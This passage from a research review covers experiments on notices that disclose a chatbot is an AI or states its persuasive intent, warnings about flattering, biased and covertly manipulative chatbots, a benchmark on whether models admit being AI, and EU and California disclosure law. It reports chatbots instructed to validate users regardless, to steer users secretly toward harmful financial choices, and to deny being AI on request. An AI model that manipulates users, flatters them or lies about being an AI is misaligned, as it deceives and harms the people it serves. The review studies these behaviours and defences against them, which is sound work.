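The intent notice lowered persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI notice (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). It reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but the method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it appears.

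People who saw the intent notice also argued back more. They scored 0.49 points higher on a seven-point scale of counterarguing, and 15.5% of them typed a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.5% of those who saw the AI notice. Tomaino suggests that people usually argue less with an AI because they think it can't change its mind. If so, knowing its purpose may give them a reason to argue anyway. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing only after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the drop in persuasion.

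The intent notice also hurt the campaign behind the chatbot. Participants rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and their support for penalising organisations that used them rose by 0.35 points. The AI notice did not hurt the campaign in this way, so a campaign that wants to look transparent has good reason to disclose the AI but not the intent.

Any part of the intent notice could have caused these effects. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its aim is alarming in a way that learning the aim alone may not be. Even without a notice, participants leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, so its aim was only partly new information. A campaign that let its chatbot be open about its purpose could use a milder notice and might lose less influence.

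Some of the drop may also have occurred because people who had just read that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion didn't want to admit that it had. A survey weeks later that didn't mention the chatbot would help check this.

The live group experiments did not include an intent notice, and its effect would probably depend on the intent. An accurate notice for ArgumentBot would have explained that it posts arguments nobody has raised, which might reassure people. An accurate notice for the voice agent Lisa would have revealed a preferred outcome. Group members could also remind each other of the notice. In the one-to-one chats, 79.1% of people remembered the intent notice, so in a group of five at least one person almost certainly would.

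### Warnings about flattery, bias and manipulation

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings about an AI that agrees too readily. Participants told a chatbot about a real conflict with another person, such as having excluded someone. The chatbot had been instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. The researchers tested a plain AI banner, one that added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

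Both flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of its objectivity and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends.

The evidence that the chatbot's influence stayed the same is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had planned to conclude that a warning was ineffective only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they had been in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings reached 0.19 and 0.20. The estimates were 0.08 and 0.09, close to the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity that the same warnings caused.

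A warning about political bias had a clearer effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also read about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever was from the opposing party.

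On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 with the short warning and 0.86 with the longer one. The short warning therefore cut persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%. A general warning that AI systems may be biased made no detectable difference. People who saw the longer party warning wrote and argued more, but were not detectably more dismissive.

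In this experiment, warnings about ChatGPT's party leanings made people harder to correct. Democrats and Republicans read opposite accounts of those leanings, while ChatGPT argued for the economists' view under instructions not to invent evidence. Reducing an AI's influence doesn't necessarily leave people better informed, and the same is true of a notice about a chatbot's intent when the chatbot is right.

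Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested warnings that appear during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people could click to see the words that used it, its name and the hidden aim it might serve.

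People moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful view without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. The interval for the difference runs from 7.9 to 16.3 points, so the warnings removed between about half and all of the chatbot's effect. The experiment didn't test the opening notice alone, so it can't show how much the tags added.

The tags were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. In a pilot, Smith and colleagues had a language model look for tactics in the text alone. Its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The humans agreed only moderately with each other. In a group chat, people also flatter each other and appeal to emotion, so tagging only the AI's messages could make the same tactics look harmless when a person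 uses them.

### Why some warnings change minds

These effects are easier to compare in standard deviations. In the table, positive figures mean the notice reduced the AI's influence. The flattery figures are for people's belief that they had been in the right.

| Notice | Compared with | Reduction in influence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice, policy chatbot | No notice | 0.00 | −0.09 to 0.09 |
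| AI banner, flattering chatbot | No notice | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| AI may be biased | No notice | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| May flatter you | No notice | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| May flatter you, with harms | No notice | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Leans towards the other party, short | No notice | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| Leans towards the other party, long | No notice | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Purpose and instructions | AI notice | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
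| Live tags on manipulation | No tags | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.68 |

The notices with clear effects all indicated which side the AI favored. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them to support a policy, or that it leans towards the other party, know which claims to doubt. People can't work that out from a notice that reads only "AI" or "may be biased".

This can't be the whole explanation, because the flattery warnings also indicated a direction, namely that the chatbot might lean the user's way. Resisting a flatterer may be harder than resisting a campaign's chatbot, because people have to argue against their own opinion rather than defend it. The flattery researchers suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their warnings did not change that feeling.

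The banner's wording was also tentative. The chatbot had instructions to side with the user every time, but the banner said only that the chatbot "may" do so. A banner that disclosed the actual instruction would be a fairer comparison with the intent notice.

Another possibility is that the flattery warnings worked in the same way as the other notices, but too weakly to detect. The warning that mentioned harms lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 standard deviations and people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.09. The intent notice raised perceived manipulation by 0.36 and reduced persuasion by 0.25. The live tags lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 and its influence by 0.50. In all three cases, the change in influence was between half and three-quarters the size of the change in trust or perceived manipulation. This comparison depends on which outcomes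 one picks, and the warning about harms had almost no effect on people's willingness to make amends.

### Notices that people miss

Most of these notices were hard to overlook. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) tested a less prominent one in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*. They had 774 German adults read a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. For half of them, a line underneath read "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

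Only 41.5% of those people said afterwards that the text had named its author, and only 35% could say that the author was an AI. Of the people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI notice, 97.8% remembered it. Some people claim to remember notices they never saw, but the gap remains after correcting for this, at about 97% against 37%. A card that blocks the screen for ten seconds is practical before a chat, but not before every message.

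The nutrition note did not significantly change any rating. Trustworthiness ratings were 0.14 standard deviations lower with the note (interval from 0.28 lower to 0.01 higher). If the note affected only the 35% who could name the source, it would have lowered their ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is not negligible. König and colleagues found no significant difference in trust after accounting for who had noticed the note. However, those who noticed it were better educated and knew more about nutrition, so they might have judged the text differently anyway.

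People also tend to drop the label when they pass information on. When the researchers had participants retell the text in a WhatsApp message, only 17 of 569 mentioned AI. About half of the 569 had seen no note, so the share among those who saw one was probably nearer 6%. In a group discussion, someone who repeats Alex's point about rare symptoms to a latecomer would probably not mention that it came from an AI.

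A more detailed label doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed 60 pupils at a Chinese high school social media posts with replies from AI accounts. One group saw the words "AI social bots" beside the account's name. Another could also hover over those words to learn that a large language model powered the account. Compared with no label, the short version raised trust in the bot and willingness to interact with it, while the detailed version had no significant effect on either.

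The analysis used only 54 questionnaires across three groups, so both results need replication. They also may not hold in other countries. The researchers cite a survey in which 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

*Always Check Important Information!* describes an experiment in which a basic disclaimer on AI-written text made no difference, while disclaimers about either AI's strengths or its limitations made the text seem more credible. Admitting limitations may make a source look honest. Unlike the intent notice, these disclaimers and the technical detail in the Chinese study did not suggest a motive that people might be wary of.

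Timing also matters, as it did in the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied. In a group chat, people who join late may never see a notice posted at the start, whereas a name tag appears with every message.

### Asking whether a member is an AI

People who see no notice can still ask whether a participant is an AI. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, measures whether AI models answer that question honestly. The researchers first gave 784 people in 49 countries scenarios such as a customer service chat or a conversation with a dating match, and had them write or say what they would ask to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions. Others were personal questions or requests for a video call, and 37% contained no clear attempt to find out.

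Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. In a group chat, a direct question could offend a real person in front of everyone else.

The researchers then asked the direct questions to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. When the researchers gave the three best text models and the three best speech models the added instruction "Never say you are AI," disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Newer models may behave differently, since these were all available by spring 2026.

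Asking whether a participant is an AI is a poor substitute for a notice, because an operator who wants to hide an AI can instruct it in one sentence not to answer honestly. Yan and colleagues did much the same when they told their AI teammates to deflect the question. In a group, unlike in a private chat, everyone sees the answer one member gets, so an honest answer informs them all, but a false denial also misleads them all.

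### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and given no later than the first interaction. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

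No notice is necessary when it is obvious that a participant is an AI. According to the compliance company TrustArc, this must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly. There is also an exception for some systems used in law enforcement.

Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognised the chatbot without a notice, so a provider could argue that the exception applied and the Act didn't require one. The experiment did not test the case where the Act clearly requires a notice, which is when people can't tell that they are dealing with an AI. Its null result is therefore a poor argument for abolishing the rule.

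Most AI members of a group chat would probably need a notice. The European Commission applies the duty to give one to systems designed for "a genuine two-way exchange" in which the AI itself communicates with people. A commercial version of Yan's teammates would fit that description. ArgumentBot is a harder case. It chose its points based on the discussion but never answered anyone, and the Commission excludes systems that merely provide automated responses. A member who pastes in text from ChatGPT would not trigger the duty, because the AI itself is not communicating with the group.

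Everyone who interacts with the AI has to know that it is an AI, so informing only the organiser is not enough. It is less clear whether someone who only reads the AI's messages is interacting with it. A name tag identifying it as an AI on each of its messages would avoid that question and also inform people who join late.

The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that offers the AI under its own name. An organiser who only adds a finished product to a chat is a *deployer*, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. But organisers become providers if they develop an AI or modify someone else's, for example by training it on new data, and then put it into service under their own name. It is unclear whether writing a page of instructions and calling the chatbot "Alex" counts as such a modification.

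Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty might cover an AI's unreviewed comment about healthcare on a public forum, but probably not a message in a private chat. The European Commission does not consider a platform a deployer if it only hosts other people's AI content.

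Neither of these duties requires anyone to disclose what the AI is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to carry their sponsors' names but do not cover chatbots. They also warn that a notice stating the AI's purpose can mislead, because it depends on what the deployer reports, and argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

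California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act has been in force since July 2019. As passed in 2018, it prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law is much narrower than *REALITYTEST* suggests when it mentions it alongside the EU Act as a law that requires AI systems to disclose what they are.

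Under that wording, an undisclosed AI that argued for a ballot measure in a neighbourhood forum could break the law if its operator meant to deceive people. An AI that only raised neglected arguments about healthcare would not, because it would not be selling anything or seeking votes. It is less clear whether the law covers an AI that builds support for a policy when no election is near. The law also applies only to public-facing websites and applications, so it is unclear whether it covers private group chats. Unlike Article 50(1), it makes the person who uses the bot responsible, and whether it applies depends on that person's purpose. To avoid liability, however, that person only has to disclose that the bot is a bot, not what it is for.
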